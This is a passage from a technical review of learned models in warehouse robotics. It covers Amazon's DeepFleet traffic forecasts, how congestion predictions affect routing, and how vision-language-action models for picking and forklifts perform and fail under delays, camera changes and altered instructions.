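| Robot-floor | 16.11 | 0.23 | 6.53 | 9.60% |
| Image-floor | 25.02 | 1.58 | 48.29 | 186.56% |
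| Graph-floor | 10.75 | 0.75 | 21.35 | 14.22% |

The robot-centric model did best on everything except the timing of loading and unloading, where the robot-floor model was best. The graph-floor model was second best at predicting position, with about a seventh of the robot-centric model's parameters. The image-floor model did badly, and its simulated robots made large jumps from one second to the next. *DeepFleet* warns against comparing the models too directly, since they differ in size and training data as well as design.

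The first three measures use dynamic time warping, which aligns the predicted and actual movements in time as well as possible before comparing them. A forecast that puts a robot on the right path but several seconds late is therefore penalized only slightly. That is reasonable for judging traffic patterns, but the position error doesn't show how well the forecast predicts whether a crossing will be empty at a particular second.

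Congestion delay is the share of travel time that robots lose because other robots are in the way. If a trip takes 80 seconds and would take 60 on an empty floor, the share is 25%. An error of 3.4% would put the forecast between about 24% and 26%. But the measure covers a whole set of trips, so a model can get the total right and still predict the jam in the wrong aisle. The developers also didn't compare DeepFleet with a simple rule, such as assuming that current delays will continue, so it is unclear how much of its accuracy a method needing much less computation could match.

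Larger versions of the robot-centric and graph-floor models had lower training error for the same amount of data. The trend for the graph-floor model was regular enough to extrapolate, and it suggests that a version with about 1 billion parameters should train on 6.6 million recorded floor episodes. A similar estimate for the robot-centric model would require longer training runs. These experiments measured how well the models fit recorded traffic, and a better fit may not make the robots faster.

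### From a forecast to a route

An earlier Amazon model shows how a forecast can affect routes. It comes from Yu and Wolf, in *Congestion Prediction for Large Fleets of Mobile Robots*, and predicts the delay in each cell over the next minute, in six windows of ten seconds. The estimated time for a trip is then

free-flow time + α × (sum of the predicted delays along the route),

where free-flow time is the time the trip would take on an empty floor. The predicted delay in a cell adds up the delays of all robots that pass through it, so α reduces this to roughly one robot's share. Yu and Wolf set it to 0.66.

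Suppose a robot can take a direct route in 40 seconds or a detour in 50, and the model predicts 30 seconds of delay on the direct route and none on the detour. The planner calculates the direct route as 40 + 0.66 × 30, or about 60 seconds, and chooses the detour. If the jam never forms, the robot has wasted ten seconds. The planner uses the delay predicted for the moment when the robot would reach each cell, so a jam that clears within 20 seconds has no effect on a robot that would arrive after 40.

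Yu and Wolf tested a learned forecast of delays in simulations of two sortation floors with 810 and 850 robots, using real package data. The baseline planner assumed that the delays of the last ten seconds would continue. With the learned forecast, the robots delivered 4.4% more packages per hour on average, and the gains ranged from 1.0% to 7.7% across the 14 scenarios. The forecast's typical error in estimated travel time was 7.6 seconds, compared with 14.7 seconds for a method that ignored delays.

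The model was less useful for the worst jams. For cells with delays of 9 to 12 seconds in the next ten-second window, its typical error was 3.05 seconds, almost the same as the simple baseline's 3.06. It beat the baseline on these cells when forecasting further ahead, but tended to underestimate long delays. Fewer than 3% of cells had any delay at a given time, so the model had few examples of serious jams to learn from.

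In these tests, a convolutional network, the type of image-processing network used in DeepFleet's image-floor model, did better than graph-based models. In DeepFleet, the graph-based approach did better, probably because the task is different. DeepFleet has to place each robot in a single cell, while a jam covers an area of the floor, which suits image processing.

A forecast can also change which robot gets a job. In the earlier example with three robots and three tasks, the best assignment gave task C to R1 and took 15 minutes in total. If the forecast adds four minutes to R1's trip, the predicted total rises to 19 minutes, so the solver switches to an 18-minute assignment that gives A to R1, B to R2 and C to R3. If the jam never forms, the fleet loses three minutes by switching. If a four-minute jam does form but the forecast misses it, the solver keeps the original assignment and the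 fleet loses only one minute. Missing a ten-minute jam would lose it seven minutes.

Yu and Wolf did not test their forecasts in task assignment. *Robotic warehousing operations* (2024) found that, in its simulations, assignments that ignored congestion lost 17% to 28% of throughput compared with a method that includes an approximate measure of congestion in its optimisation. In two of the large test cases, however, the loss works out at only about 10% and 13%. An operator may therefore get part of the benefit without a foundation model.

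Acting on a forecast also changes the traffic. If many robots avoid the same aisle, they may jam the next one. Yu and Wolf's model takes the planned paths as input, so its next forecast can include the new jam, but by then the robots may already be on their way. DeepFleet learned from traffic under Amazon's existing control software, and its accuracy could fall once its forecasts start to change the routes, a drop that tests on recorded traffic can't reveal.

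### When the forecast is wrong

DeepFleet's forecasts can take the same form as commands. Three of the models output an action for every robot, and the fourth could run fast enough for a controller that updates one to five times a second. An engineer could send such outputs straight to the robots, which would turn a forecast that R1 will enter a crossing into a command to enter it. *DeepFleet* doesn't report anyone doing this, and the central coordinator still issues the tasks.

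The paper gives few details of how the real robots avoid collisions. The collision rules it describes apply to the simulated robots in a forecast. In the robot-centric model, for example, a simulated robot reserves the cells it is about to cross and waits if another robot has already reserved one. The developers compare the image-floor model's rule for settling such conflicts with the live controller's rule, but they don't describe the controller. The paper therefore doesn't establish that collision avoidance on the real floor is independent of the forecasts.

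According to Amazon, its pod-carrying Hercules robots take overall direction from central planning software but use their own cameras to distinguish people, pods and other robots in their path. An assessor should still confirm that a robot stops for an obstacle in an aisle that the forecast shows as clear, and check that nobody has used the forecasts to justify higher speeds or shorter stopping distances, because a wrong forecast could then contribute to an injury.

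If collision avoidance really is separate, a wrong forecast mainly causes delays. Suppose the forecast shows a narrow aisle as clear and the planner sends in a robot from each end. The robots stop before they collide, but neither can continue until the fleet manager backs one out. If more robots have queued up behind them, it may not be able to, and someone may have to walk onto the floor to clear the jam, which exposes them to moving machines unless the area has been made safe first.

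The effect of a forecasting error depends heavily on how crowded the floor is. *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?* (2023) simulated a warehouse with a growing number of robots heading for a packing station. Over a range of arrival rates, some runs reached maximum throughput while others became completely congested and delivered almost nothing. On a floor close to that range, a small forecasting error could have a large effect, and an average over many shifts could hide the few that collapsed.

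Some researchers limit the effect of such errors by combining learning with a classical planner. In a method from MIT and the warehouse automation company Symbotic, a neural network decides which robots should have priority, and a conventional algorithm then plans their paths. A poor priority can make a robot wait too long, but the path planner still checks for conflicts. MIT News reports that throughput in simulated warehouses was about 25% higher than with other methods. Symbotic funded the work, and the system is still far from deployment. An earlier method, described in MIT's *New AI model could streamline operations in a robotic warehouse*, learns to choose which groups of robots to replan and clears congestion nearly four times faster than a strong random search.

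### Amazon's 10% claim

When Amazon announced DeepFleet in June 2025, it said the model would improve the travel time of its robot fleet by 10%, but gave no baseline, test method or list of sites. Amazon Science later wrote that DeepFleet could "already help assign tasks to our robots" and route them around congestion, increasing the efficiency of robot deployments by 10%. The same article ends by describing task assignment as a longer-term goal, after congestion prediction. It is therefore unclear whether the 10% is a forecast, a simulation result or a measurement from working warehouses, and which use of the model it refers to.

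The DeepFleet paper doesn't establish whether travel time falls by 10%, because it measures forecasting errors, not travel time. The nearest published result is Yu and Wolf's 4.4% increase in packages delivered per hour. The two figures may be closer than they look, since a 10% cut in travel time shortens the whole job by only 5% if robots spend half of each job driving. But the older result isn't evidence for the new claim, because it comes from a different model tested in simulation.

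*Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) lists DeepFleet among the company's recent advances, and *Amazon Kerahkan 1 Juta Robot di Gudang, Ekspansi Otomatisasi Bayangi Masa Depan* (JawaPos, 2026) describes it as helping to anticipate congestion. Neither Amazon nor anyone independent seems to have since published a measurement that supports the 10% figure. An operator who hears a similar claim from a supplier should ask for a comparison on the same floor, at similar order volumes, with the forecasts switched on and off. The comparison should include the number of deadlocks as well as the average travel time.

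## Fitting a vision-language-action model into a picking cell

After a mobile robot brings a shelf to the picking station, an arm picks the item. If a VLA controls that arm, its errors immediately become movements, whereas a wrong traffic forecast mostly causes delays. Engineers can limit the effect of those errors by choosing which part of the job to give the model. To make that choice, they need to know how a VLA produces a movement and how long that takes.

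### From camera images to a movement

*π₀* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design that several current VLAs build on. Siemens and a Toyota research laboratory both started from its successor, π₀.₅, when they tried VLAs on industrial tasks.

The model receives two or three camera images, an instruction such as "pick up the phone case", and the angles of the arm's joints. An encoder converts the images into lists of numbers in the same format that the language model uses for words, so one network can process both. In π₀ this network is PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, already trained on web data to relate pictures and words. A network with 300 million parameters, called the action expert, then produces an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. A chunk in π₀ contains 50 actions, or one second of movement at 50 actions per second.

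The action expert produces the chunk by flow matching, a method that starts with random numbers and turns them step by step into a movement. For training, the developers take a chunk A from a recorded demonstration, draw random noise ε of the same size, and mix the two:

A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε,

where τ runs from 0 (only noise) to 1 (only the demonstration). The network v receives the mixture, the value of τ and the observation o, which consists of the images, instruction and joint angles. Its target is the direction from the noise to the demonstration, A − ε. Training therefore minimises the average of

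‖v(A(τ), o, τ) − (A − ε)‖².

The original paper gives the target as ε − A, which doesn't fit its own rule for generating movements. *Cortex 2.0* (Aida, Amer and colleagues, 2026) gives the consistent version.

When the robot is working, there is no demonstration to aim for. The software draws fresh noise at τ = 0 and repeats the step

A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δ · v(A(τ), o, τ)

until τ reaches 1. In π₀ the step size δ is 0.1, so this takes ten steps. Take a single number in the chunk, such as a 5 mm movement of the tool, and suppose the noise for it is −3. The target is 5 − (−3) = 8. If the network predicts 8 every time, each step adds 0.8, and after ten steps the number has gone from −3 to 5. A real network predicts all the numbers in the chunk together, and its predictions vary from step to step.

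Because the starting noise is random, the same scene can lead to different movements. This is useful when there are several good ways to do something. If some demonstrations went left around an obstacle and others went right, the model can reproduce either path, while an average of the two would run into the obstacle. But one good movement in a test doesn't show what the arm will do the next time it faces the same scene, so testers have to test each scene repeatedly.

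The training formula only rewards movements that resemble the demonstrations and has no term for collisions, forces or people, so the choice of demonstrations matters. The developers of π₀ first trained it on over 10,000 hours of varied robot data, then fine-tuned it on smaller, higher-quality datasets for particular tasks. They point out that a model trained only on high-quality data doesn't learn to recover from mistakes, because such data contain hardly any.

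### What a delay does

The arm needs its next chunk of actions before it has finished the current one. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) defines the inference delay as the time from taking the image until the chunk is ready, including computing and network time. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports a computing time of 150 milliseconds for π₀.₅. A tool moving at half a metre per second travels 7.5 cm in that time.

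The simplest solution is to stop the arm between chunks while the model computes. This slows every pick, and the pauses also create a problem for the model because they make the arm move differently than it did in the demonstrations.

Alternatively, the software can compute the next chunk while the arm carries out the current one. The new chunk is then based on an old image and may not continue the current movement. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an arm whose current chunk goes over an obstacle while the new one goes under it. Switching between the two jerks the arm violently, while averaging them is gentler but still gives poor movements.

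Real-time chunking makes each new chunk of actions fit the old one. It freezes the actions that the arm will have completed by the time the new chunk is ready, and generates the rest as a continuation. The old chunk's remaining actions still influence the new one, but less the further ahead they are, so new information from the cameras can change the plan. With this method, a robot lit a match despite delays of more than 300 milliseconds, and completed the same motion 20% faster than with pauses. However, *Same Path, Less Time* found that the extra calculation increased computing time for π₀.₅ to 1.79 times the normal level, or about 270 milliseconds.

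Even when the transition is smooth, the new chunk is based on an old image. If a neighbouring item slides over the phone case during the delay, the arm keeps moving towards where the phone case was visible. *FutureRTC* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier methods, including real-time chunking, and tries to predict what the cameras will show when the arm starts the new chunk. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compared four remedies in simulation, with delays of up to 20 control steps. Among the methods that change the training, simulating delays during training was the most robust, and it adds no computing time when the robot is working.

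Other developers try to shorten the computation itself. *FlashVLA* (2026) reports that generating the actions takes up 75% of the computing time of π₀.₅, and that its faster method cuts the time per action by a factor of up to 2.43. In *Same Path, Less Time*, the ten generation steps account for only about half of the computing time, so a buyer can't assume the speed-up will be the same on other hardware.

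Several arms may also share computers over a network. *ROSA* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated robots that sent recorded camera images to eight graphics processors, which also ran models for planning, safety checks and monitoring progress. With 32 robots and the processors split equally between models, the typical wait for an action chunk was 534.5 milliseconds, and none of the answers met the 200-millisecond limit. A scheduler reduced the wait to 83.8 milliseconds and met the limit 99.96% of the time by dividing the processors better and limiting how often each robot could send a request. Jiang and colleagues expect a well-designed wireless network to add less than 5 milliseconds.

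A buyer therefore can't learn much about delays on a busy shift from a demonstration with one arm, and should ask for measurements with the whole fleet running. The buyer should also ask what the arm does when a chunk arrives late or not at all. In Jiang and colleagues' system, engineers can set the robot to stop and resend the request, and to call a person after several misses in a row. Motor control and emergency stopping remain on the robot, so a network failure can't disable them.

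### Handling only the exceptions

The most cautious way to use a VLA is to leave ordinary picks to conventional software and use the model only when that software fails. For example, if a suction arm drops the same book twice, a conventional cell would call a person. A cell with a VLA can try the model first and call a person only if that fails too.

The Polish company Nomagic uses a VLA for such cases at Brack.Alltron, a Swiss online retailer. Nomagic (2026) announced in May that the retailer was using VLAs in live operations and that its robots worked through nights and Sundays, but gave no performance figures. Two months later, Kahn (2026) reported in *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* that the company claimed to have roughly halved the rate of interventions caused by the robots. The report doesn't give the original rate, the number of picks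 or the period covered, and there is no independent measurement.

A VLA doesn't have to be very reliable to achieve such a reduction. If it receives only the picks that would otherwise go to a person, it can halve the interventions by completing half of those picks. The same success rate on all picks would bring the station to a halt. Nomagic says that its VLAs don't reach 99.9% success on their own, and that no other company's VLAs do so at customers' sites. The company relies on its older software, which it calls a harness, to catch the model's errors and enforce safety. How much the harness improves overall reliability depends on which errors it can detect.

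An assessor should pay particular attention to the handover between the conventional software and the VLA, and find out which conditions start the VLA, where and how fast it may move the arm, and what ends the attempt. The conventional software must also recheck the scene before it takes back control, because a failed attempt may have pushed the book against the side of the bin or pulled other items on top of it. Tests on ordinary picks are of little use here because the VLA never handles them.

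Nomagic trains its VLAs mainly on recordings from robots already working for customers, which the company says complete millions of picks a month. Markus Wulfmeier, its chief scientist, told Kahn that simulation and remote-controlled demonstrations can bring a model to about 80% on a fairly wide range of tasks, a level he considers almost useless in a warehouse. He and Nomagic's chief executive expect better models to make parts of the harness unnecessary over time. If any such part is removed, an operator should treat the result as a new system to approve, even if the robot and the task stay the same.

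### Choosing between imagined futures

Sereact, the company behind PickGPT, gives its VLA more authority in Cortex 2.0. The model controls the arm throughout, but a planner first compares several ways in which the task might continue. A world model, which is a network that predicts how a scene will change, generates these possible futures as compressed image data. Another network gives each future j a score:

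Sⱼ = Δpⱼ − λρⱼ + βdⱼ.

Here Δpⱼ is the estimated progress towards finishing the task, ρⱼ is the probability of a failure along the way, and dⱼ is the probability of completing the task. The weights λ and β set how strongly the failure and completion probabilities affect the score. The planner selects the future with the highest score, and the policy uses that future as an additional input when it generates the next action chunk.

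Suppose the arm can pull the book out slowly or quickly. The slow option has a progress of 0.30, a risk of 0.10 and a completion probability of 0.80. The quick one has 0.40, 0.30 and 0.85. With a risk weight of λ = 1 and a completion weight of β = 0.5, the slow option scores higher, at 0.60 against 0.525. If an engineer lowers λ to 0.2, the quick option scores higher, at 0.765 against 0.68. Changing a single weight can change how the arm behaves without retraining, so the record of what the site has approved should include the weights.

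The scoring network learned from real recordings with known outcomes. According to Aida and colleagues, its risk term penalises events such as hard contact, squeezing, impacts on edges and scraping. These mostly concern damage to goods, so a low risk score doesn't show that a worker's hand is safe. The formula also selects the best available future even if all of them are bad, so a cell needs a separate rule for when to stop. The planner scores an imagined scene before the policy generates the actual movement. The chosen future influences that movement, but the arm may not produce it.

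Sereact tested the system on four tasks against three other policies: π₀.₅, Diffusion Policy, which is a smaller model without pretraining on robot data, and RDT-2, a model for two-armed robots. The table gives the success rate, with the number of human interventions in brackets:

| Task | Cortex 2.0 | π₀.₅ | Diffusion Policy | RDT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving items between bins | 0.98 (0) | 0.70 (2) | 0.56 (4) | 0.40 (7) |
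| Separating items from trash | 0.95 (0) | 0.61 (53) | 0.47 (59) | 0.18 (95) |
| Sorting screws | 0.98 (0) | 0.40 (24) | 0.20 (16) | 0.00 (50) |
| Unpacking a shoebox | 0.96 (0) | 0.60 (5) | 0.12 (9) | 0.00 (10) |

These are the company's own results, from 16 trials of the first task and ten of each of the others. The success rates also measure different things. The first includes partial credit, and the two sorting tasks count individual operations. The paper says only complete unpacking counts for the shoebox, but the rates of 0.96 and 0.12 must have been calculated another way, because ten all-or-nothing trials can only produce multiples of 0.1.

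Intervention counts can miss errors. When Cortex 2.0 separated items from trash, about one in 20 operations failed, although nobody had to step in. In a warehouse, an item in the wrong bin might go unnoticed until a customer opens the parcel.

It is also unclear how much the planner contributed. All four policies had the same computing budget for training on the tasks, but Cortex 2.0 had also learned from over 10 million episodes recorded on Sereact's working robots. In a separate test, Cortex 2.0 succeeded 96.2% of the time with only one imagined future, when it had nothing to choose between, and 99.6% of the time with 30. Comparing futures therefore added 3.4 percentage points, much less than the gap to the other policies in the table, so most of the advantage probably comes from elsewhere, such as the additional data.

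Planning with 30 futures took 9.2 seconds per step, compared with 0.31 for one. Sereact used two futures in the main tests, which should take about 0.6 seconds per step if the time grows linearly with the number of futures. A chunk lasts 0.4 seconds, so the arm would have to wait between chunks or use the same plan for several of them. Aida and colleagues suggest using more futures where mistakes have serious consequences, as in packing, and fewer where the arm can try again.

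### Controlling the whole task

A VLA can also do the entire job without a planner or conventional picking software. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on three industrial tasks in *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications*. Without fine-tuning, none of the VLAs they evaluated grasped the objects. After fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations per task, π₀ picked up objects in 40% to 60% of trials and placed them precisely in 40% to 50%. The average placing error was 2.2 cm and 12.4 degrees. When the team hid 30% of the wrist camera's image, precise placing fell to 20% on all three tasks. These percentages are rough, with only ten trials per condition, but they are far too low for unattended work.

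Siemens used much more data for a single job in its factory in Erlangen, Germany. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes the work in enough detail to serve as a model procedure. The robot had to pick up a transparent bag from a pile and put it into the space beside the main product in a cardboard box. Each bag held a manual and a cable, and nothing could stick out above the product, or the box wouldn't close.

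The team began in a laboratory copy of the cell, where an operator moved the two robot arms by remote control while software recorded the movements and camera images. People normally shake such a bag to settle its contents and curl it to fit the space. Both motions were hard to demonstrate consistently, and a repeated motion like shaking is also hard for a model with no memory of what it has just done. The team therefore had one arm lift the bag so that gravity settled the contents, then put it in the box. The other arm pushed in anything that stuck out and pressed the bag flat. Working out this method took about 900 demonstrations, or episodes.

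The team then had about two weeks on the factory floor. It fixed the box and the bin in place and added lights to keep conditions constant, so even this flexible system needed some of the preparation that conventional automation requires. The first round of data collection used an easy version of the task, and later rounds removed the simplifications:

| Data | Episodes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
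| Round 1 | 693 | Few bags, contents settled on one side, every bag easy to grasp |
| Round 2 | 199 | As in round 1, but the robot has to move some bags before grasping them |
| Round 3 | 1,401 | Dense piles with the contents scrambled, as in production |
| Recovery | 242 | Failed grasps, several bags picked at once, poor placement |

After each round, people reviewed every episode and removed the faulty ones, which made up less than 5%. The team then fine-tuned the original π₀.₅ on all the data collected so far and tested the result. The model had to succeed at least 70% of the time before the next round could begin. Between rounds, the operators recorded recovery episodes for the failures they had seen. The 2,535 episodes from the factory total about ten hours.

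For the final tests, the robot had to empty a bin of 30 bags, with one minute for each. It did this once with settled contents and twice under production conditions. The team recorded the errors in the two production trials, where a single failed attempt could include more than one:

| Error | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Contents left on top of the product | 65% |
| Several bags picked at once | 23% |
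| Bag not fully in the box | 15% |
| Poor or failed grasp | 15% |

The paper states that the success rate "did not meet expectations" but doesn't give it, though it can be estimated from the failure percentages. In one trial, two kinds of error each occurred in 7.7% of failures and another in 23%, which matches one and three out of 13. The shares for both trials together also fit a total of 26 failures. This would mean 13 failures for every 30 bags, or a success rate of about 57%. This figure is an inference, and the percentages would also fit 26 failures per trial, but the resulting success rate of 13% seems unlikely for a model that had passed 70% in the easier rounds.

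Zhu and colleagues trace many of the failures to cameras with a poor view of the objects. Small parts could be hidden under the manual, and the wrist camera viewed the box at an extreme angle. The team suggests adding a view from the second arm's camera, since more demonstrations from the same cameras would not supply the missing information. It also notes that operators staged the failures in its recovery data, and these may differ from the model's own. Letting the model run until it fails and then having an operator take over would give more realistic examples.

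Anyone copying the procedure should add a fixed test at the end. The team used the 70% mark only to decide when to move on to harder conditions, and it is far below what a production line needs. A site should set the rate required for live operation before the trial starts, when there is less temptation to lower it.

### Unloading a pallet

The same approach can control a vehicle. *Integration of Vision-Language-Action Control for Autonomous Forklift Unloading with Limited Real-World Data* (Oishi and Ito, 2026) fine-tuned π₀.₅ to drive a 1:14-scale forklift. The forklift had to take a pallet from a model truck, reverse while searching for a coloured zone, and set the pallet down there. The model received images from two cameras and the vehicle's speed, turning rate and fork height, and it controlled the throttle, steering and fork.

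The original π₀.₅ had learned mainly from robot arms. To adapt it, Oishi and Ito used 9.38 hours of simulated driving followed by 0.8 hours of real demonstrations. They also trained it to identify the current stage of the task, such as picking up the pallet or backing out. They compared this version with three others, in 18 trials each:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Simulated and real data, with stage recognition | 100% |
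| Simulated and real data, without stage recognition | 39% |
| Real data only | 50% |
| Simulated data only | 0% |

Without stage recognition, the forklift most often failed by taking the pallet to the wrong place, so the model could drive well and still not follow the instruction. The simulated data seem to have helped a great deal, although the version with only real data was also trained for a third as many steps. The perfect score calls for some caution, because a forklift that fails one time in ten would still have about a 15% chance of completing all 18 trials.

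Oishi and Ito handled delay by having the forklift carry out only the second half of each 400-millisecond chunk of predicted movement. Computing a chunk took about 100 milliseconds, and the system started a new one every 200. Each action was therefore based on an image 200 to 400 milliseconds old. A full-size forklift driving at two metres per second would travel 40 to 80 cm in that time.

The tests took place in the same two settings as the real demonstrations, and the forklift always started about 15 cm from the pallet. It never had to free a jammed pallet or pull one forward from deep inside the truck. Oishi and Ito say a full-size forklift will need further tests with its real dynamics, noisier sensors and safety constraints.

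### Matching the arrangement to the task

For goods that conventional software already picks well, a VLA is most useful for the exceptions. It needs recordings of the robot getting stuck, which a large supplier can collect across many sites. A single site with two arms that each call for help ten times a day would gather only about 600 in a month. Someone still has to be on call, including at night, but this is not a new role, and the person should have less to do as the model improves.

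Comparing imagined futures makes more sense for jobs where an early mistake spoils the later steps. Pressing on the wrong side of a shoebox, for example, can punch a hole in it. Most operators couldn't collect the data needed to build such a system. Besides its 10 million recorded episodes, Sereact collected between 2,900 and 8,700 demonstrations for each of the two-armed tasks. An operator would have to buy the system and test it on its own goods, with a person at the cell until the system matches the company's figures of zero interventions there.

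Giving a VLA the whole task is worth trying when conventional programming has no good method, a failed attempt does little harm, and a separate check can find the failure. Packing soft bags meets these conditions, since a sensor could detect anything sticking out before the box closes. Siemens needed more than 3,400 demonstrations, including those from the laboratory, plus operators to record them and people to review every one. If the estimate of 13 failures per 30 bags is right, a cell packing one bag a minute would fail 26 times an hour and still need a worker beside it all the time. Wulfmeier says even one intervention an hour often makes automation uneconomic.

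Pallets are a poor candidate for now, because a dropped load can injure someone and the evidence comes from a small model. To produce their training data, Oishi and Ito drove a simulated forklift with conventional path planning and steering, which used exact positions from the simulator and completed 898 of 1,179 runs. A site that can accurately measure the positions of its pallets and trucks should first test how well conventional control handles the pallets.

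## How learned robots fail differently from classical automation

When a conventional picking cell drops a book, an engineer can tell from its logs whether the software outlined the wrong object, chose a poor grasp or lost the suction seal. A vision-language-action model (VLA) has no separate stages to inspect, so the engineer has to work out from the camera images, the instruction and the movement why the robot moved as it did.

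The table compares the two kinds of system on five events to expect at a picking station. The classical rows are based on how such cells work, with Amazon's Vulcan Pick as the main example, rather than on failure counts. The VLA rows are based partly on experiments, mostly in simulation, and partly on how the models work.

| Event and system | What goes wrong | Does the system detect it? | Does it repeat? | How an engineer finds the cause |
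|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown item, classical | The software finds no match, or pairs the item with the wrong listed product | Only if the match scores poorly | Yes, until someone adds photographs or corrects the stock record | Look up the match and its score |
| Unknown item, VLA | The arm grasps badly or takes a familiar item | Not unless training covered such cases | Often, with varying movements | Swap in known items and rerun the scene |
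| Moved camera, classical | Every grasp is off by a similar distance | Only with a calibration check | On every pick | Measure a marker in a known position |
| Moved camera, VLA | Success falls by an unpredictable amount | No | Failures become more frequent, but single picks vary | Move the camera back and rerun many picks |
| Changed instruction, classical | The cell rejects an unknown product code but obeys a valid wrong one | Format errors only | Whenever the record is wrong | Compare the order with the pick log |
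| Changed instruction, VLA | The arm carries out a task from its training instead | No, and the grasp may look perfect | Often | Change only the named item and keep the scene |
| Person in the workspace, classical | The programmed movement continues | Only with sensors fitted for that purpose | Whenever the same trigger occurs | Check the trigger, the safety logs and any video |
| Person in the workspace, VLA | The movement may continue or change | Only with sensors fitted for that purpose | Unknown | Difficult, because no written rule governs the response |
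| Failed grasp, classical | The cup loses the item | Yes, with a pressure sensor | Up to the programmed retry limit | Check the pressure and the chosen grasp |
| Failed grasp, VLA | The arm may try the same thing again | Only if the images show the failure and training covered it | Possibly without end | Replay the images and test similar scenes |

### A moved camera or a different starting pose

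A classical cell converts positions in the image into positions in the room, using a stored measurement of where the camera is. If a knock turns the camera by two degrees, an object one metre away appears about 3.5 cm from its true position, and the arm misses every item by a similar distance. A suction cup that lands 3.5 cm off may still grip a large book, so the fault can go unnoticed until the station receives smaller goods. Once an engineer suspects the camera, a single measurement confirms the fault.

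A VLA such as π₀ has no stored camera position to correct. Its training has tied its movements to how scenes looked in the demonstrations. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, measured what happens when the scene looks different. They tested ten models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, and changed one condition at a time. The table shows the success rates of π₀ and of OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of an open model, with the average fall across all ten:

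| Change | π₀ | OpenVLA-OFT | Average fall, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | – |
| Camera position | 15.8% | 59.7% | 62 points |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 60 points |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 40 points |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | 30 points |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 30 points |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 25 points |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 23 points |

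The paper calls the changes modest, but some of the camera changes were large, including doubling the camera's distance from the scene. A knock from a passing cart would move the camera much less. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a VLA fails when its camera turns by two degrees.

The starting-pose result matters most for cells that use a VLA only for exceptions, because the failed attempt may have left the arm in any pose. If the demonstrations all began from one pose, the conventional software should return the arm to that pose before it hands over control.

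When Fei and colleagues added unfamiliar objects to the scene, several models did almost as well as before, but they did much worse when the object the arm had to pick up was moved. The models seem to have partly memorised where each object would be. LIBERO's demonstrations make this more likely because they show each task in almost the same way each time. A model fine-tuned on real bins, where items lie in all sorts of positions, should rely less on fixed positions, though it could still rely on a fixed camera.

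More varied training helps with some of these changes. After the team fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 demonstrations with varied conditions, its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with changed starting poses it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The training used the same kinds of change as the test, so these gains may not carry over to other kinds.

A different design can also help, but may bring other weaknesses. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a small additional network that processes fresh images at every control step. Without varied training, the model scored 77.2% with moved cameras and 68.4% with changed starting poses. But it scored only 53.5% under changed lighting and 55.6% with changed backgrounds, where the best of the other models exceeded 90%.

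Warehouse conditions also change together. When Fei and colleagues combined two changes, OpenVLA-OFT did worse than its results for each change alone would predict. A supplier who has tested a new camera position and new lamps separately still needs to test them together.

### A changed instruction

Rewording the instruction caused one of the smallest falls in success. To find out why, Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the set of tasks that involve picking up different objects. When they changed the request from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, with both in view, success dropped almost to zero because the model usually still went for the soup.

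The model was robust to rewording largely because the wording had little effect on its choice. A test that only rephrases requests can't reveal this, since a model that ignores the instruction scores as well as one that follows it. To detect this, the tester has to name a different item in the same scene and see whether the choice changes.

Newer models fail that test as well, including on real robots. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, left each scene unchanged and asked for another object that the robot could see and reach. They tested π₀.₅, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, and two models that also learn to predict how a scene will change, FastWAM and LingBot-VA:

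| Model and setting | Completed the requested task | Completed the original task instead |
|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅, simulation | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| π₀.₅, real robot | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 3.3% | 90.8% |

A simple classifier could identify the newly requested object from the models' internal values with high accuracy, even though the arm went elsewhere. The images contributed far more to the movement than the words did. So an engineer who finds the right item represented inside a model can't assume that the arm will pick it.

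How much the instruction matters depends on the training data. When given an unrelated sentence instead of the instruction, π₀.₅ still completed 64.9% of tasks in a set where each scene had its own usual target. In another set, ten tasks shared one scene, so the image didn't reveal which task the robot should do, and the same change cut success from 98.0% to 11.7%.

Even when the instruction does affect the choice, it can lead to the wrong task. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 381 simulated trials in which they changed the instruction or the scene. In 69% of them, π₀.₅ followed a behaviour from its training, usually the original task but sometimes another trained task or a mixture. It followed the change at least approximately in 27% and moved without a clear pattern in 4%. Excluding trials in which the trained behaviour could still have been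 correct, the share that followed trained behaviour rises to 87%.

In one example, a robot told to put a plate on the cabinet puts a bowl there instead. Its grasp is clean and its movement smooth, so the error is in the goal rather than the control of the arm. The clearest evidence of this comes from nine trials in which two objects were swapped and then shifted by 10 cm. In all nine, the arm adjusted to the shift but went to the object in the familiar place instead of the one named in the instruction.

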